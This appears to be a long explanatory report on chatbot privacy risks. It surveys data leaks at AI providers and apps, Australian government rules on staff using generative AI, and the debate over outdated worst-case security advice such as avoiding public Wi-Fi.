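On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own history. OpenAI publicly blamed a bug in an open-source library that its servers used to fetch stored data. If two people were active at about the same time, one might also have seen the first message of the other's new chat. The bug may also have revealed payment details, such as names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the bug and added a check that the data its servers return belongs to the person requesting it.

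Mireshghallah and Li list two later faults at large providers. In July 2025 it became public that a flaw in Meta AI had let users view other people's private prompts and the answers to them. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open and control a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including chat history and secret keys. One chat can fill many lines and some lines held no chat, so the number of people affected could be much smaller than a million. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported the problem.

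The largest case of 2026 involved Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes its users' messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An independent researcher who goes by Harry found that its database was open and held 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reported that the files contained each person's complete chat history and that some users had asked how to kill themselves painlessly. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reported that the developer, Codeway, fixed the fault across all its apps within hours of hearing about it. Neither article establishes how long the database had been open.

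In October, researchers at Cybernews found a similar fault at 302.ai, a smaller AI service. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) counted 17.6 million exposed files. Fewer than one in a hundred were chat logs, but that was still more than 144,000 logs containing personal information. Cybernews did not confirm any malicious access.

An open database lets strangers read chats, but strictly speaking, a chat is exposed only when somebody reads it. Harry took a sample of a million messages from 60,000 Chat & Ask AI users, about a quarter of one percent of the people in the database. They are the only users whose messages a stranger is known to have copied. It is unknown whether anyone less scrupulous found the database first, so the figure of 25 million users may overstate the exposure about four hundredfold or be close to right.

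The worst-case rule of typing nothing sensitive would have protected users here, who had no setting to change and no way to see the fault. Calibrated guidance could have helped only if it covered more than the model. Someone who had carefully read OpenAI's help pages would have understood OpenAI's own practices, but Chat & Ask AI kept its own copy of everything. Useful advice would have been to use the model maker's own app, or to leave names out when using anyone else's.

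The tips at the end of the Malwarebytes article include that second piece of advice. The first tip is to choose a chatbot that doesn't train on user data, but this would have made no difference, because a database can be open whether or not anyone trains on its contents.

Chat & Ask AI stored its data with Firebase, a Google service for app developers. Firebase's default settings make it easy for outsiders to count as authenticated users, according to 404 Media, and developers often fail to tighten the rules on who can read the data. Harry scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the same fault in 103 of them. Stricter defaults at Google would have protected the users of all those apps, even when developers never thought about security.

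Nezhad and colleagues also mention Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot accused of repeating addresses and bank account details from its training data, which came from the messaging app KakaoTalk. Advice about what to tell a chatbot would not have protected the people who wrote those messages, because they were writing to one another.

### Intruders

The best evidence on intruders comes from a study of stolen prompts that Dragos, an industrial security company, published in November 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the company planted "canary tokens" in about two million prompts and sent the prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and working login keys for empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service. Nobody had an honest reason to use the keys, so when someone did, Dragos knew which prompt that person had read.

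From July to November, Dragos caught attackers stealing data from three companies that run AI models for other businesses. Constantin (2026) reported in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the earliest breach dated from mid-July and that none of the companies knew of it until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred keys, and tested some of the keys within hours. The companies were processing real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

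Some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention flag. An intruder inside the system can copy a request as the system processes it, so the flag lowers p, but not to zero. Most of the affected traffic came from software rather than people typing into ChatGPT or Claude, and Dragos reported no breach of those two apps. But someone using a small app built on other companies' models usually can't tell which company runs the model.

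OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many such companies, described its response in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three of the companies, withdrew zero-retention status from 125 of its access points and notified customers who might be affected. It is also adapting Dragos's method to run the same checks continuously.

No calibrated adviser could have warned people about these three companies in October, because the companies themselves didn't know. Among the incidents here, this is the strongest evidence for the worst-case rule, especially for passwords and keys, which people should also withhold under the cost-loss rule. Mireshghallah and Li cite losses of up to $100,000 a day from hijacked access to AI services. Atlas Cloud, which resells models, applied the worst-case rule afterward, advising customers who had used certain models to treat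 every secret they had sent as exposed and revoke it. That made sense even though most of the keys were probably safe, because replacing a key takes little effort.

General guidance could still have reduced the risk without naming the companies. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) recommends giving sensitive material directly to the company that provides the service, because each extra company in the chain can see the whole prompt and answer. Running an open model on one's own computer keeps the prompt off other people's servers, though the cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for this costs $6,950.

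Intruders also get into chats through users' accounts. Mireshghallah and Li report that more than 225,000 OpenAI logins appeared on criminal marketplaces. Anyone who bought a working login could read that account's whole chat history. Calibrated guidance includes a simple remedy, a unique password and a second login step, which the worst-case rule alone would not lead anyone to adopt.

### Companies that pass chats on

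Some companies also pass chats to outsiders in the ordinary course of business, without a mistaken click, a fault or a theft. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested the websites of 42 chatbots, some general and some for health, law or education. They recorded what each site sent out and matched it to the user action that triggered it. Twenty-one of the sites sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies, and nine sent the user's prompts word for word. Many also sent the user's email address, which lets a tracking company link a conversation to a person.

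Such a title can reveal a lot because it usually summarises the chat. A tracking company that receives "Explaining high liver enzymes" with an email address has learned much of what the blood test showed. The loss is probably smaller than if an employer saw the result, but exposure is routine on these sites. For someone using one of the nine, the probability of exposure by this route is close to 1, so the worst-case rule describes the risk better than a reassuring estimate for chatbots in general.

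Dragos found a similar problem among resellers. In one marketplace, requests go to whichever seller offers the lowest price, and a seller who switches on logging can read and keep them. The sellers Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections, and were trying the planted logins one at a time. Dragos also found that one Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts it received, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection.

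MiniMax, an AI developer, said in a notice that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them. It has turned this off on the routes it has confirmed. Apart from the links, it found no sign that outsiders had received prompts or answers.

Users can't see most of this, so advice can do little more than steer them towards particular services. But the tracking scripts run in the user's browser, so a tracker blocker may stop some of them. A site that removed the scripts from its chat pages would protect all its users.

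### From counts to odds

Dividing each count by the number of users, apps or prompts it came from gives a rough rate. The table uses OpenAI's 2026 figure of 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had fewer users when the incidents happened, so the first three rates should be somewhat higher than shown.

| What somebody counted | Count | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT chats in Google's results, 2025 | 4,500 | 1 billion users | 1 in 220,000 |
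| Shared ChatGPT chats in the Internet Archive, 2025 | 100,000 | 1 billion users | 1 in 10,000 |
| OpenAI logins on criminal marketplaces | 225,000 | 1 billion users | 1 in 4,400 |
| Keys stolen in the largest breach that Dragos found, 2026 | about 200 | 2 million prompts | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chatbot sites sending prompts to trackers, 2026 | 9 | 42 sites | 1 in 5 |
| iPhone apps with the Firebase fault, 2026 | 103 | 200 apps | 1 in 2 |
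| Chat & Ask AI users in the open database, 2026 | 25 million | 50 million claimed users | 1 in 2 |

None of these rates is the value of p in the cost-loss rule for a particular message. The first two rows include some people who wanted to publish their chats. The chance of being in either row is zero for someone who never presses "Share" and high for someone who ticks the box, so an average over a billion people is wrong for both. Both rows count shared ChatGPT chats, but they differ by a factor of 22 because one counts chats found through a Google search and the other counts chats saved by an archive.

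Researchers chose which 42 sites and 200 apps to test. Each counts once, whether it has a thousand users or fifty million, so the share of people affected could be very different from 1 in 5.

The list gives only a minimum count of leaks. Three companies leaked customers' prompts for up to four months without noticing, and the public learned of it only because an outside firm had planted bait. Even the bait misses thieves who read a prompt but don't use the keys. Companies also don't publish every leak they notice. OpenRouter says that some affected companies have not posted about their incidents, and by 1 December it had not named the three it removed. Researchers also find faults that are easy to scan for, such as open databases, more readily than they detect an employee reading chats without permission.

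None of the reports on these incidents identifies a user who lost a job, a relationship or money because a stranger read a chat. That is weak evidence of safety, because a person passed over for promotion might never learn that it was because their employer had seen their blood test.

Counting disclosures to a chatbot as public exposures also makes the record look worse than it is. Mireshghallah and Li's list of incidents includes Samsung employees giving company secrets to ChatGPT, and a similar upload in New South Wales made news in 2025. There is no public evidence that a stranger read the data in either case.

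The incidents aren't enough to estimate p or set an upper limit on it, but they show that p is above zero even for the largest providers. They also support a rough ranking of risk, because a message typed into the model maker's own app and never shared has fewer known ways of becoming public than the same message in an app someone else built on the model.

The ranking can change what a person should do. In the blood test example, asking with the name attached was worthwhile as long as p stayed below 1 in 250. Suppose the person uses an unfamiliar phone app with a 1 in 2 chance of having an open database, as in Harry's scan. If employers found out about one in a hundred people whose results were in an open database, p would be 1 in 200, and the person should keep the named test out of the app. If it were one in a thousand, p would be 1 in 2,000, and asking would be worthwhile. Nobody knows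 which rate is closer, but the person doesn't need to know if they remove the name.

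## A government rule that was rewritten: Australia, 2023 to 2025

The person with the blood test weighs their own loss against their own benefit. A public servant who pastes a case file into ChatGPT benefits, but the government or the people in the file bear the loss. Governments therefore write rules for their staff. Australia's federal government adopted a worst-case rule in 2023 and rewrote it less than two years later.

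### The golden rule of 2023

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the Australian Government on digital policy, first issued guidance on generative AI in July 2023. In November it added two "golden rules". The first was that staff should be able to explain and justify their decisions. The second, in its *Interim guidance on government use of public generative AI tools* (2023), was "Assume any information you input into public generative AI tools could become public." The agency also told staff not to enter anything that could reveal classified, personal or otherwise sensitive information.

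The Digital Transformation Agency (2023) still wanted staff to weigh risks and benefits case by case, and offered the two golden rules to make this easier. If staff memorised only one part of the guidance, the agency wanted it to be these rules.

The detailed guidance was stricter than the slogan. Staff could enter government information only if it was already public or if publishing it would be acceptable. Only someone with formal authority to release information could decide what was acceptable, so a junior official could not clear even a harmless unpublished draft alone.

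The DTA illustrated the rule with four invented officials. Angus, who is analysing a public dataset, may use ChatGPT Plus. Nick may ask for a project plan template but may not name the project, his agency or his colleagues. Roque, who is checking monitor specifications for a tender, may ask about monitors but should leave out the word "tender", because together with his official email address it could reveal that his agency is about to buy some. Nick and Roque get much the same answer without the sensitive details. Stephanie, who needs slides for a report due that day, may upload only non-sensitive material, such as figures already on a government website. If her figures are unpublished, she has to make the slides herself or start from a generic template.

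The DTA based the rule on uncertainty rather than evidence of leaks. It said that outside companies store what staff type, and "we do not know who has access to it". It defined a public tool as any widely available tool that an agency had not assessed and approved for sensitive data, including the enterprise version of Microsoft Copilot. Assuming the worst about an unchecked service is reasonable for a while, but the assumption prevents more useful work as more staff find uses for the service.

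### Permission by class

The Department of Home Affairs, which sets security policy for federal bodies, published a new advisory on 7 October 2025, according to its *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF* (2025). The advisory, *OFFICIAL Information Use with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, allows federal bodies to use OFFICIAL information with generative AI. Six days later the Digital Transformation Agency replaced its interim guidance. Its new rules, in *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly*, allow staff to enter OFFICIAL information into public tools if their own agency permits it. Staff must not enter personal information, other people's copyright material, or anything classed OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above.

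The classes rank information by the harm a leak would cause. NSW Government (2021) and the South Australian Government's *Protecting Official Information* describe the same five classes for state staff. The first two columns below follow their descriptions, and the third gives the federal rule.

| Class | Expected harm if it gets out | May federal staff enter it in a public AI tool? |
|---|---|---|
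| OFFICIAL | Low; most routine information, including ordinary drafts | Yes, if their agency allows it and it contains no personal information |
| OFFICIAL: Sensitive | Low to medium; limited damage to a person, an organisation or the government | No |
| PROTECTED | High | No |
| SECRET | Extreme | No |
| TOP SECRET | Catastrophic | No |

The New South Wales scheme of 2021 treats OFFICIAL: Sensitive as sensitive but not as "security classified". *Assessing the Security Value of Public Sector Information*, from Victoria's information commissioner (OVIC), notes that the federal framework now recognises it as a security classification. An official who learned the older scheme could think a ban on "security classified" information starts at PROTECTED. The DTA avoids this confusion by specifying "OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above".

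Sorting by class calibrates the advice only to the size of the loss, since the class is a rough grade for L in the cost-loss rule. An official doesn't have to estimate anything, because whoever marked the document has already judged the harm. Like the worst-case rule, the advice needs little upkeep, because an OFFICIAL document stays OFFICIAL when a provider changes its terms. Unlike that rule, it distinguishes a staff roster from a budget secret.

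The method works less well for prompts because nobody marks them. Roque's giveaway word would not be in any marked document. Taken together, several OFFICIAL documents can also reveal something that no single one does, a danger the DTA had warned about in 2023.

A separate ban on personal information applies whatever the class. It is easier to defend than a ban on asking about one's own blood test, because the official gains from the upload while the person in the file bears the loss and doesn't know that anyone is considering the upload.

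### The approved providers

Home Affairs also lets agencies give staff access to products hosted by OpenAI, Anthropic or any firm certified under the government's Hosting Certification Framework. Any other provider must first pass an assessment of foreign ownership, control or influence. Sixteen firms are certified, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several Australian hosting firms. Adding OpenAI and Anthropic gives 18, which matches the DTA's count. Home Affairs confirmed that Google's approval covers Gemini, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs to unleash AI on sensitive government data*.

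The ownership check covers who might put pressure on a company. It doesn't cover how long the company keeps a chat, whether it trains on the chat or who can read it, and these can differ between two accounts at the same company. Agencies must still put each tool through their usual authorisation process, where they can ask about these things. The law firm Mallesons notes in *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* (2025) that a direction of February 2025 had already banned DeepSeek's products from federal systems. But an ownership check would not have found a fault like DeepSeek's open database at any company.

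### Why the government changed the rule

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2025) gave practical reasons. Search engines, browsers and office programs now include generative AI, so staff may use it without noticing. Restricting access doesn't remove the demand, and it leaves staff without the experience to use the tools well. Lucy Poole, the DTA's deputy chief executive, said it did not want staff in any agency "using these tools without proper advice". The DTA's companion guide for agencies, *Managing access to public generative AI tools*, adds that restrictive policies drive "significant shadow usage", meaning use that the employer can't see.

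These arguments concern the benefits of AI and whether staff follow the rules. The DTA did not argue that leaks had proved rarer than it feared in 2023. A looser rule that staff follow may keep more sensitive information out of chatbots than a strict one they ignore, so the argument about adherence is sound if the shadow use is real, but the DTA gives no figure for that use.

### The sentence that stayed

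The new staff guidance still includes the line "Assume anything you enter into a public generative AI tool could be made public," but it lets staff enter OFFICIAL information, much of which is unpublished.

The two are consistent if the line is a limit on acceptable loss. Staff should enter only what the government could accept being published, and the government has decided in advance that OFFICIAL information meets that test once personal details are removed. Nobody has to believe that publication is likely. Suppose a draft procedure for booking meeting rooms would cause 5 dollars' worth of embarrassment if published, and the chatbot saves 20 dollars' worth of time. Using the chatbot is worthwhile even if publication is certain.

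They don't fit if staff read the line as the DTA explained it in 2023. That year, the DTA concluded from almost the same words that staff could use only information fit for "public consumption", and that only someone with authority could clear unpublished material. An official who still reads the line that way must treat pasting a draft into ChatGPT as publishing it without permission.

The conflict is sharpest for OFFICIAL documents whose release would be awkward. Suppose an unpublished options paper would cause $500 of trouble if it got out, and using the chatbot saves $50 of work. If publication is certain, the official should keep the paper out of the chatbot. The permission to enter it makes sense only if the chance of publication is below 1 in 10, and the guidance includes no estimate of that chance.

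The first reading is better because it leaves both sentences true. The literal wording also supports it, since "could be made public" means only that disclosure is possible. But an official trained under the old guidance has no reason to suspect that the line now permits more. The permission and the line may fit together awkwardly because the permission rests on the Home Affairs advisory, while the DTA carried the line over from its own earlier text.

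Even careful readers can drop the word "assume" when they restate the rule. Mallesons' *Not sensitive?*, a summary for clients, tells staff that inputs and outputs "could be made public" when they use public tools. The DTA states as fact only that the tool's provider may receive them. One law firm's summary is limited evidence, but it shows an instruction turning into a statement of fact, and the same seems likely to happen with "treat it as public".

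### The New South Wales upload

The best-known Australian breach of this kind happened while the golden rule was in force, but in a different government, that of New South Wales. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the NSW Reconstruction Authority uploaded to ChatGPT a spreadsheet from a program for flood-affected homeowners in the Northern Rivers region. According to the Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows. It held information about 2,031 people, including names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information, but no passport, driver's licence, Medicare or tax file numbers.

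The breach fell under the state's Privacy and Personal Information Protection Act 1998, and the Authority reported it to the state's Privacy Commissioner under that Act. The Authority had not authorised the use of ChatGPT. The federal guidance did not apply, because it covers people working with federal government information, and state bodies have to follow the federal security framework only when they handle federal classified material, as Mallesons explains.

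This case is a poor test of bans, because it is unclear how well staff knew about this one. There is no record of what the worker had been told in March 2025. After the breach, the Authority issued "clear guidance" on unapproved AI platforms and added AI to its privacy management plan. An independent review found that the Authority needed stronger policies, clearer decision-making and more regular checks of its data security.

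The case shows that a rule without supporting measures can fail. It can't show how often rules fail, because there is no record of staff who wanted to use ChatGPT and decided against it. It also doesn't favour either federal approach, since both the 2023 and the 2025 guidance prohibit entering personal information. It would support the DTA's argument about shadow use only if an approved tool could have done the job and the worker would have preferred it. The Authority doesn't explain what the job was. If it only involved counting or sorting cases, deleting the name and address columns first would have made the upload much less dangerous.

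The Authority has since blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools and limited manual downloads from its main systems. These measures work even when staff have not read the rules or are in a hurry.

The breach also offers some evidence about the belief that anything typed into a chatbot becomes public. The Authority reports no evidence that the data is available online or that a third party has seen it, and the state's cyber security agency is still searching. The search could find a copy on a public website or a criminal forum, but it could not show whether a reviewer at OpenAI had opened the file or whether OpenAI had trained on it. If the worker used a personal account and deleted the chat between mid-April and late September 2025, the New York court order would have required OpenAI to keep a copy.

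The NSW Reconstruction Authority's messages make it hard for a homeowner to decide how worried to be. On its page for residents, it calls the risk of misuse low. But in a March 2026 notice, on a register for breaches likely to cause serious harm, it lists the time the information was available as "Ongoing".

### Civil service rules elsewhere

The UK Government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* (2024), since replaced by a newer framework, prohibited entering sensitive information, personal data or anything that revealed the government's unannounced intentions. Its general test was whether information could do damage "if compromised or lost". This test limits the possible damage without implying how likely a loss is. The Australian line has to be read the same way to be consistent with the new permission. The British guidance also gave a less careful reason, comparing the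 tools to social media sites.

The Australian permission would not transfer to Britain, even though both governments use the label OFFICIAL. Under the UK Government's *Security Classifications Policy*, OFFICIAL covers information that could cause up to moderate damage, and OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is a marking within that class rather than a separate tier. A British official who applied the Australian rule to everything marked OFFICIAL could enter much more harmful material than the rule allows in Australia.

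*Scottish civil servants told not to discuss policy with ChatGPT* (Villegas, 2025) reports that civil servants were told to share nothing that they "would not be happy to share with a member of the public", and not to ask what might happen if the Scottish Government set the driving age at 12. The reason given was that generative AI "works like a giant database", so the question could link the government with the idea and similar text could come up in other users' searches.

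That explanation is wrong. A language model does not store each prompt where the next user's question can retrieve it, and even a model trained on the chat would be very unlikely to repeat one unremarkable question. The instruction is sensible, because a provider's staff or a thief could read a question that reveals an unannounced policy. But an official who believed the explanation might think that leaving out the words "Scottish Government" solved the problem, and would overlook the account name, the stored chat and the people who can open it. The Scottish Government released the text in *Guidance on the use of ChatGPT or AI large language models* (2025), and said there that this was the only guidance it had issued to staff on the subject.

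Other governments draw the line in different places:

- Canada's federal staff may use public tools only for suitable unclassified information, and never for personal information, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your daily work*.
- The State of Oregon sorts by class, as Australia does, and restricts Copilot and similar tools to data it labels "Published" or "Limited".
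- Malaysia's tourism ministry, MOTAC, lets staff use AI tools but forbids entering any official government data.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions effectively banned ChatGPT and similar tools in 2024, then lifted the ban in May 2025, except for DeepSeek (Trendall, 2025, *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools*).

### What staff did before and after

No published data shows whether Australian officials typed sensitive information into chatbots less under the golden rule or under its replacement, or which of the two left them better informed. The Australian Public Service Commission's *2025 APS Employee Census open source data dictionary* (2025), which covers the annual survey of federal staff, lists questions on workload, bullying and corruption, but none on AI.

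The National Archives of Australia surveyed federal agencies about AI, and 87% of those that responded were using it, according to IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work* (2026). The survey counted agencies rather than people. It ran from September to December 2025, so some agencies may have answered before the rule changed and others after.

*Australian office staff flout AI rules, study finds* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the closest figures on behaviour, from a survey of 250 Australian office workers by PagerDuty, which sells software for managing IT operations. The survey found that many of them entered sensitive business information into public AI services without permission. This supports the DTA's view that people work around restrictions, though the survey was small, came from a vendor and was not about public servants. It also can't show whether a rule based on classes would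 work better.

A later comparison would also be hard to interpret. In November 2025 the government announced a plan to give every public servant access to generative AI (iTnews, *Gov reveals AI plan as Home Affairs pursues industry briefings*). In 2026 the federal security framework also gained provisions on AI training (Department of Home Affairs, *PSPF Release 2026 now available*). If uploads to public chatbots fall, the new wording may be the cause, or staff may simply have a government tool on their laptops and less reason to open a public one.

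## Public Wi-Fi and passwords: security advice that outlived its reasons

The Australian government rewrote its golden rule on chatbots after less than two years. Older worst-case rules about computers have lasted much longer. People still hear that they should avoid public Wi-Fi, change their passwords every few months and never charge a phone from a public USB port, as if an attacker were always present. On 24 November 2025 a group of security professionals published an open letter asking advisers to drop these rules.

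### The open letter

Bob Lord, a former security official at Yahoo and the Democratic National Committee, organised the letter, and more than 80 people signed it, according to CyberScoop's *This campaign aims to tackle persistent security myths*. The signatories include Jen Easterly, former head of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and Ciaran Martin, former head of its British counterpart, the NCSC. Lord calls the advice they object to "hacklore", a blend of "hacking" and "folklore".

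In Hacklore's *An Open Letter* (2025), the signatories list six pieces of advice to retire.

| Advice | Why the signatories want to retire it |
|---|---|
| Avoid public Wi-Fi | Encryption protects traffic even on open networks, and large-scale attacks are "exceedingly rare" |
| Never scan QR codes | The danger comes from scam sites, which people can reach in other ways too |
| Never charge from public USB ports | Nobody has verified a case affecting everyday users |
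| Turn off Bluetooth and NFC, the short-range radio used for contactless payment | Attacks usually need special hardware, physical closeness and an unpatched device |
| Regularly clear cookies | Websites can track people in other ways |
| Regularly change passwords | No evidence links it to less crime, and people often respond with weaker or reused passwords |

In their place, the signatories recommend keeping devices and apps updated, turning on multi-factor authentication (a second login step, such as a code), using a different long passphrase for each account, and letting a password manager create and store the passphrases. Their advice is for ordinary people and small businesses and explicitly excludes "high-risk individuals". They also want software makers to fix insecure products instead of expecting a billion users to change their habits.

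The signatories give no attack rates for any of the six. They rely on their experience of real breaches, which is good evidence of what commonly goes wrong. But some have a commercial interest. They include the security chiefs of 1Password and Dashlane, which sell password managers, and the head of the FIDO Alliance, which promotes passkeys, a login method the signatories recommend.

### How encryption changed public Wi-Fi

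Avoiding public Wi-Fi used to be good advice. Web pages loaded over plain HTTP travel as readable text, so anyone on the same open network with the right software could read them. Herley noted in 2009 that Gmail, Hotmail, Yahoo, Facebook and MySpace encrypted the user's password at login but left the rest of the visit unencrypted. Someone at the next table in a café could therefore read a person's email without the password, or copy the cookie that kept the person logged in and use the account. Free tools made this easy even for people with little skill. The probability of harm was substantial, and waiting until they got home was a small inconvenience for most people, so the advice passed the cost-loss test.

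HTTPS, the secure version of HTTP, encrypts the traffic between the browser and the website. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that it carried 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 and 95–99% by around 2020. Much of the remainder is traffic to devices on the user's own network, such as a router's settings page. Someone snooping on a café's Wi-Fi can still see some of the user's activity and can block or delay connections, but can't read an encrypted email.

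Website owners and browser makers did this work, and users benefited without changing their habits. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, now tells the public that connecting through public Wi-Fi "is usually safe" because most websites use encryption. *Public Wi-Fi Security and the Spread of Fear, Uncertainty, and Doubt* (2026) calls the blanket claim that public Wi-Fi is insecure a myth. It attributes some of the warnings to outdated assumptions and says commercial incentives make the problem worse.

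Encryption left one gap, the web page that many hotels, airports and cafés make people go through before they can get online. To show that page, the network has to intercept an unencrypted request from the device, and an attacker who controls the network can do the same. A Microsoft engineer's blog post, text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2026), adds that these pages differ at almost every venue, so people are used to following unfamiliar instructions on them.

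Four days after the letter, a court in Perth jailed a man for seven years and four months for offences that included exploiting this habit. According to the Australian Federal Police statement *WA man jailed for stealing intimate material* (2025), he carried a device that copied the names of networks that nearby phones already trusted. The phones joined automatically, and a fake page asked their owners to log in with an email or social media account. Police found evidence of these pages at three airports and on domestic flights. He also broke into women's online accounts and stole intimate images.

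In the same statement the police advised people to use a VPN, which encrypts everything a device sends, and not to bank online over public Wi-Fi. Neither precaution would have stopped him from collecting passwords, because his network never connected anyone to the internet. A VPN would have had nothing to connect through, and nobody could have reached their bank. The police also gave two tips that did match the crime, to avoid any network that asks for an email or social media login and to turn Wi-Fi off in public places.

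### Password changes and USB chargers

Changing a password regularly helps only if somebody steals it and waits before using it. Suppose a person changes their password every 90 days, and a thief steals it on a random day. If the thief uses it within a day, there is about a 1 in 90 chance that the person changes it in time. If the thief waits a month, the chance is 1 in 3. Herley made the same point without the numbers and judged the benefit marginal. The 2025 signatories think regular changes may be harmful, because people who have to keep inventing passwords choose weaker ones.

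Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now explains on its website why it is bad advice to tell people to change their passwords often, according to Hacklore's *Additional Resources*. In November 2025 the FCC, the American communications regulator, was still telling travellers to change the passwords on all their devices when they got home.

Opinion on reusing passwords has moved the other way. In 2009 the average person had about 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, and Herley thought that using a different password for every account would reduce risk only slightly for almost four times the effort. The 2025 signatories call uniqueness "critical", because a breach at one site can open a person's accounts at others. Password managers have also removed most of the need to remember passwords. Someone who still relied on Herley's 2009 estimate would be ignoring one of the more useful pieces of advice,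 so cost-benefit advice can also go out of date.

The USB rule began with a demonstration at a 2013 security conference. Researchers from the Georgia Institute of Technology plugged an up-to-date Apple device into a charger they had built, and within a minute the charger installed a malicious app without the user touching anything. Phones now ask the user before exchanging data with a connected device. Tom Kirkham, who runs a security company, says in Communications of the ACM's *Juice Jacking* that no report of a real victim has stood up to scrutiny.

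In 2025, researchers in Austria built a charger that got around the question by imitating the user's taps to approve the transfer. It worked on 11 Android and Apple devices, and it extracted files from two of them while they were locked. Most of the manufacturers have been patching the flaw. The attack is a reason to install updates, but it doesn't show that anyone has put such a charger in an airport.

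Kirkham accepts the worst-case rule anyway, because he thinks a little paranoia does no harm if it keeps people away from unfamiliar ports. For one person on one trip, he is probably right. Bringing a plug is almost no trouble, though the chance of harm from a port is also close to zero. The main drawback of the rule is that an airport notice about chargers takes the place of one about something more likely to happen.

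### Who kept the advice

American agencies have been inconsistent about this advice, sometimes even within one agency. The FCC took down its page on USB chargers, according to The Hacklore Newsletter's *Holiday Travel Hacklore Update* (2026). But it still advised international travellers not to shop or bank over public Wi-Fi, on a tips page it last reviewed the day after the open letter. The agency also suggested that they test whether a network was secure by trying to join it with the wrong password.

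In a March 2025 post, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) warned travellers not to plug their phones into airport USB ports and reminded them of the dangers of free Wi-Fi. USA Today, Forbes and ZDNet covered the post during the next holiday season. The FBI has also advised people to avoid public charging stations, according to 9to5Mac.

Herley explained this in 2009 by comparing withdrawing advice to declassifying documents, where the person who makes the decision takes all the risk and gets none of the benefit. An agency that drops its warning about chargers looks negligent if somebody then loses their data, but if it keeps the warning, nobody can point to a person the warning harmed.

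Advice also reaches people it wasn't meant for. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI published a report for senior officials, lawyers, journalists, activists and others whom a government might spy on. PC World then presented the report's recommendations to ordinary readers, according to the campaign's newsletter. In a later issue, The Hacklore Newsletter (2026), Lord asked reporters to find out how often an attack happens before they repeat a warning about it. Worst-case advice leaves out this probability, p.

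### Herley's case for ignoring advice

Sixteen years before the letter, Herley argued that people are right to reject much of the security advice they receive. In his phishing example, checking web addresses took up far more of people's time than the attacks did, because everyone has to follow the advice every day, while an attack harms only a few people, usually once.

If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up, the average loss per user is six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day takes more time than it saves, even if it stops the attack completely.

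Herley also calculated that an hour of effort from each of the 180 million online adults in the US, valued at twice the minimum wage, was worth $2.6 billion. He thought advisers treated users' time as free, and that much of their advice would do more harm than the attacks if people followed it.

The calculation works best when time is the main loss. Herley could assume this for bank fraud because American banks usually refunded the money. If a stranger steals a woman's private photographs, her loss can't be refunded, and an average measured in hours leaves it out. His figures also count everyone equally, although he recommended aiming advice at the people most at risk.

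Herley went too far in claiming that users understand the risks better than their advisers. He inferred this from the fact that people ignored advice that wasn't worth following. But people who ignore all security advice because it is tedious will ignore the bad advice too, so ignoring it doesn't show that they understand the risks. Herley himself cites research by Adams and Sasse which found that people got around password rules partly because they understood the threats poorly. Users may have behaved sensibly even though their beliefs were wrong.

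Most of the signatories' replacements do well on Herley's test because they take effort mainly once. If turning on automatic updates takes five minutes and the setting lasts five years, that averages about a sixth of a second a day. Multi-factor authentication takes more effort because some logins require the second step again, but the signatories suggest starting with the accounts that matter most, such as email and banking.

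### A limited budget for security

Each piece of advice can be worth the effort even when the whole collection is too much. People and organisations can follow only so many security instructions, a limit that Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) called the "compliance budget". They found that employees commonly got around rules on handling data and routinely ignored instructions to encrypt laptops and portable drives. Herley concluded that people who have reached this limit can take on a new precaution only by dropping an old one. The US government's list of security tips at the time had 51 entries, each with at least a page of explanation.

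The budget is hard to measure, because employees who ignore an encryption rule may have run out of patience or may never have intended to follow it. Still, the idea explains why a harmless-looking rule can do damage. In Consumer Reports, a security expert named Wisniewski says that most people have only so much patience and effort for staying safe online, and would probably do better to use it on passwords and two-factor authentication than on avoiding public Wi-Fi.

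Redmiles and colleagues later evaluated several hundred pieces of online security advice and found that the main problem was deciding which to follow first. People could generally understand the advice, but neither they nor the experts were good at ranking it. When experts endorse almost every item on a long list, they leave the choice to readers, who are the least able to make it.

Lord's campaign does rank threats. *Hacklore, the Valentine's Day Edition* (The Hacklore Newsletter, 2026) attributes most account takeovers to phishing, impersonation, reused passwords and missing multi-factor authentication. It gives no percentages, so a reader can't tell how much more common these four causes are than others. The same issue criticises the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, for still telling people never to log in to an account on public Wi-Fi.

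### Replies to the letter

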